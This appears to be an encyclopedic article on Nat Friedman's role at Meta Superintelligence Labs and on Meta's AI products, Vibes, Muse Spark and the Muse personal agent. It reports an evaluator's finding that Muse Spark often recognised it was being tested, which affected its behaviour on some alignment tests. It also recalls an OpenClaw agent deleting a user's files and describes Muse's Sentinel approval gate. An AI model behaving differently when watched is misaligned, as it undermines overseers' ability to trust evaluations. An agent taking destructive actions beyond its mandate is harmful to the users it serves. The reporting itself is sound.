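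Wang also describes how Friedman influenced Meta's choice of product. Wang thinks Friedman was the first person in MSL to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks through its user's accounts and devices. Friedman started using it in early 2026, connected it to the cameras in his house and told it to do whatever it took to make him drink more water. He told the Stripe audience that on 29 January it ordered him into the kitchen, watched him drink a bottle and sent him a photograph with the words "Good job". He then persuaded Wang to try OpenClaw. In February both men sent memos to Meta's board arguing for personal agents. Friedman wrote two, "The Claw's the Law" and "Trust Is a Must", and Wang says the ideas in them became central to the product.

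In *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, another Chinese account of the interview, 龙 reports Wang as also saying that if one person's point of view runs through all of Muse, it is Friedman's. Wang has good reason to be generous to a close colleague after a successful launch. But someone who writes directly to the board and chooses the division's main consumer product has real authority, regardless of his formal rank.

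Friedman's exact title is unclear. People often call him MSL's head of product, which is a fair description of the job, but Zuckerberg's memo doesn't use that title. YesPress, a profile site, gives "VP of Product and Applied Research" but cites no source for it, so it isn't strong evidence. Ten months after he joined Meta, Stripe listed him only as an investor and entrepreneur.

As of December 2026, Friedman appears to lead Products and Applied Research at MSL and report to Wang. The most recent direct evidence for the reporting line is Wang's email of August 2025. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, still called Wang chief AI officer in October 2026. The newest evidence that Friedman remained in the job is Wang's interview with Senra, published on 11 October. They recorded it on 5 October, since Senra mentions that it was the fifteenth anniversary of Steve Jobs's death. There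 is no report since then that Friedman has left or changed roles.

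## AI products released since September 2025

### Vibes

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in the Meta AI app and on the web on 25 September 2025, about five weeks after Friedman took charge of its AI product teams. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes*, users can scroll through other people's clips, make their own, or remix a clip by changing its style or adding music. They can also post the results to Instagram and Facebook. An Instagram user who sees one of these videos can tap through to the Meta AI app and remix it, so Meta could use its most popular apps to find users for a newer one.

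Vibes relied on models from outside Meta. On 22 August, Wang had announced that Meta would license "aesthetic technology" from Midjourney, which makes AI image and video generators. Meta already had its own image generator and video editor (Engadget, *Meta is licensing Midjourney's AI image and video tech*), so it presumably thought Midjourney's output looked better. Before the announcement, Upstarts Media (2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the two companies had discussed some kind of acquisition and that Meta had also held exploratory talks with other AI video startups. Meta declined to comment.

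According to Website Planet, Wang named the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs as a second partner for Vibes at the feed's launch. Zuckerberg said only that MSL would work with both companies on upcoming projects, according to a summary of his post in Engadget's *Meta now has a feed for AI slop*.

Midjourney's website listed Friedman as an adviser in the company's early years. It is unclear whether he still advised the company in August 2025, held shares in it, or had any part in the licence. Startups often pay advisers in shares, so Meta had some reason to disclose the connection, but Engadget's excerpt from Wang's announcement doesn't mention Friedman.

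Many people disliked Vibes immediately. The top comments under Zuckerberg's Instagram post about it included "gang nobody want this" and "ew". Engadget called the videos "AI slop" in its headline, using the common insult for low-quality AI-generated content.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, liked Vibes. He argued that viewers of most feeds now have to keep working out whether a video is real. Everything on Vibes is openly artificial, so he could relax, and he found its fantasy landscapes calming. He also thought Meta had chosen the biggest audience, people who only consume, based on an old rule of thumb that they make up 90% of internet users, while 9% edit or share and 1% create.

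Thompson soon decided that his taste was unusual. Five days after Vibes came out, OpenAI released Sora, an app in which people could put themselves and their friends into AI videos, and it climbed the App Store charts. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he conceded that "way more people like Sora than Vibes" and that he had underestimated how much people enjoy making things. The charts are an imperfect comparison because they track downloads, and anyone who already had the Meta AI app could use Vibes without downloading anything. There doesn't seem to be a good public figure for the number of Vibes users, so his verdict is hard to check.

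### Reports of rushed launches

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Friedman was under growing pressure to deliver results. NDTV's *Suffocating Management* (2025), which summarises the report, describes tension between him and Zuckerberg and says that some of his staff felt Meta was launching products too early in order to beat competitors.

The only specific example in the summaries is Vibes, which insiders said Meta had rushed out to get ahead of Sora. Landymore's *Zuckerberg Already Blowing Up Relationship With New Head of AI* makes a narrower claim, that some of Friedman's team were frustrated by what they perceived as a rushed release. Benzinga's *Meta's 'Highest-Paid' Employee Is Reportedly Unhappy With Zuckerberg* (2025) states the staff's opinion as fact, saying that the urgency "has led to premature product launches".

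Meta disputed parts of the report, but apparently not this one. Its reply, as given by Benzinga, is only about the reliability of public AI leaderboards and some criticism of Meta's policies.

The claim is plausible because the two launches were only five days apart, and Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that a company that builds too slowly will be "out of position" on the most important technology. But the evidence is a few anonymous employees' opinion of one product. Meta also called the first version of Vibes an "early preview", so it didn't present the product as finished. The most common public complaint was that nobody wanted a feed of AI videos, which a few more months of work probably wouldn't have fixed.

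### Moltbook and Muse Spark

In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write the posts. TBPN Digest lists the purchase under 10 March and reports that Moltbook's co-founders are joining MSL. It also lists Friedman as a person mentioned in connection with the story, but that doesn't show that he arranged the deal. The timing suggests his involvement a little more strongly, because he and Wang had sent Meta's board their memos in favour of personal agents a month earlier. Many of the agents on Moltbook also ran on OpenClaw, the software that Friedman had persuaded Wang to try.

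On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, MSL's first model, and used it to run the Meta AI assistant in its app and on the web. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the Ray-Ban glasses would follow within weeks. Meta's earlier models had answered at once, but Muse Spark could reason through a problem in steps. It could also use other software and split a hard question among several "subagents" working in parallel. Meta called it "small and fast by design", which suits a free assistant with a billion users.

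In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark was competitive with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it beat them on a benchmark of difficult health questions, a subject people often ask assistants about. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks that require many actions. The personal agent Friedman had been arguing for needs both abilities, so in April Muse Spark was good enough for a chatbot but not yet for that product.

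The testing firm Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the firm had observed. Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a small number of alignment tests, but decided it was not a reason to delay the release. This awareness makes good test results a weaker guide to how the assistant will behave with real users.

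Press coverage, including Kahn's article, credited Wang with Muse Spark. *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), a Financial Times piece that Ars Technica carried in June, also credits him and calls the model the company's "most credible AI model yet". Crediting Wang seems fair for the model itself. Friedman's group had to put it into the assistant, but neither article describes what Friedman did.

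By July Meta also had its own new image and video models. Fortune (2026) described their output as impressive. But Meta had let people use AI to edit photos that others had posted on public Instagram accounts, without asking the owners, and many Instagram users were outraged. It isn't clear whether Friedman's group or Cox's made that decision.

### How the Muse agent works

Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can take on tasks such as booking a flight or selling a car. While Muse was in development, The Information reported that Meta was building a consumer version of OpenClaw under the name Hatch and training it on simulated websites, including versions of DoorDash, Etsy and Outlook. Six days before the launch, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, an update aimed at coding and agent tasks. Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal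 agent work continues* (2026) that the update's improvements would help with personal agents.

A user can ask Muse to plan a dinner party by messaging it in the Muse app or on WhatsApp. Muse works in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, with its own browser and files. Other users' agents can't reach that machine. Muse can look up recipes, recall that one guest is vegetarian, fill a basket at an online grocer and draft the invitations while the user isn't using their phone.

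According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the approval of a second program, called Sentinel. If the user has already authorised that kind of action, Sentinel lets it through. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks the user. In the dinner example, Muse could browse recipes freely but would normally have to ask before sending the invitations or paying for the food.

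Passwords and card details stay in secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them. Stripe's Link service can issue a card number that works only once, so a dishonest shop can't charge the card again.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* recalls a recent accident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the computer of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she gave it access to her email. Sentinel should make such accidents rarer, but a lot depends on the permissions that users grant. Letting Muse read email but not send any limits the damage it can do, whereas giving it full control of an inbox authorises in advance many of the actions that Sentinel would otherwise stop. Having Muse ask before every action wouldn't solve this, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Meta's executives told Axios that they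 knew of this problem, and that Muse therefore asks only about more sensitive actions.

Sentinel also doesn't protect users from Meta itself. David Singleton, MSL's vice-president of engineering for consumer products, told Wired that Meta could technically look inside users' machines but that its rules forbid this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta promised a "confidential" version by the end of 2026, in which only the user would hold the encryption key. It says it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but it can train its models on people's interactions unless they opt out.

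The launch coverage from Axios, SiliconANGLE and TechRepublic doesn't mention Friedman. Axios credits Wang with the models and Zuckerberg with the push for personal agents. The best evidence for Friedman's influence is still Wang's October interview with Senra.

### Prices and the dispute with Amazon

Muse is free up to 100 million tokens a week (a token is a piece of text about four characters long). TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) lists two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. Wang expects the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users, but SiliconANGLE wrote that people with many tasks to automate would probably have to pay.

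Wang is probably right about most people. An agent uses far more text than its owner reads, because it rereads its notes and web pages at each step. But if a step takes 50,000 tokens, the free allowance still covers 2,000 steps a week.

Muse carries no adverts to pay for its computing. At Meta's Connect conference in September, Zuckerberg said the company expected to profit over time "by taking a small fee from transactions". In *Muse's mission*, the programmer and blogger Reece (2026) welcomed this as a big change for a company that depends on advertising, which he blames for addictive products and lost privacy. But he thought privacy mattered even more with an agent. If Meta took 1%, a user would need to spend $2,000 a month through Muse for the fees to equal the price of one Power subscription.

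This plan depends on shops giving Muse access, and on 20 September Amazon, the biggest in America, refused. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta had declined the request, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). When Muse tries to shop on Amazon, a pop-up now appears with a notice that it isn't authorised.

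Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without identifying itself as an agent. TechSpot says the first charge partly contradicts Meta's assurances about passwords, but both companies could be right, because Meta's system can store a customer's Amazon password even if the shopping model never reads it. The second charge is harder to answer, since a shop can't decide whether to allow agents if it can't tell which visitors are agents.

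Amazon also has a commercial motive. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that picks the cheapest suitable product is unlikely to be swayed by sponsored listings. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, and it earlier threatened Perplexity, one of the first AI Grant companies, over its Comet browser. There appears to have been no lawsuit or settlement between Amazon and Meta since.

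Like Amazon, the restaurant-booking service Resy objects to agents. Axios reports that Resy has warned it will delete the accounts of people who use them.

### Early growth and reviews

Muse has been popular, though the figures are rough. Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people had used it, and that demand was so high he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits, according to a headline in Fortune. "Used" may include people who tried it once, and Meta doesn't appear to have published daily or weekly user counts. By early October, Muse had spent some time at the top of the US App Store's free app chart, ahead of ChatGPT.

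John Collison, host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, told Zuckerberg and Wang in the episode *Muse Wonder* (2026) that third-party reports suggested Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app yet. Collison is not neutral, because his company, Stripe, handles payments for Muse and he was to advise NFDG after Friedman and Gross left.

His guests used Muse in fairly unusual ways. Wang's agent buys obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg's agent watches him through cameras in his gym and coaches him in mixed martial arts between rounds. The breaks last a minute, so when the advice took 30 seconds to arrive, he told the agent to speed itself up.

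Reviewers disagree about how original Muse is. The blogger John Gruber called it "groundbreaking technically" because every user gets a whole computer in Meta's cloud. Reece replied that OpenAI had offered much the same thing for months with ChatGPT Work but hadn't publicized it. The product designer Polat (2026), in *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, agreed that other agents had offered all of Muse's main parts for over a year. He thought Meta had succeeded because it combined them well and could afford to give the product away. OpenAI released its own always-on agents while he was writing.

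Moore (2026) was much less impressed, complaining in the opinion piece *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* that Muse "wants to take the life out of your life". The piece appeared four days after the launch, when there was little evidence of how ordinary people would use Muse.
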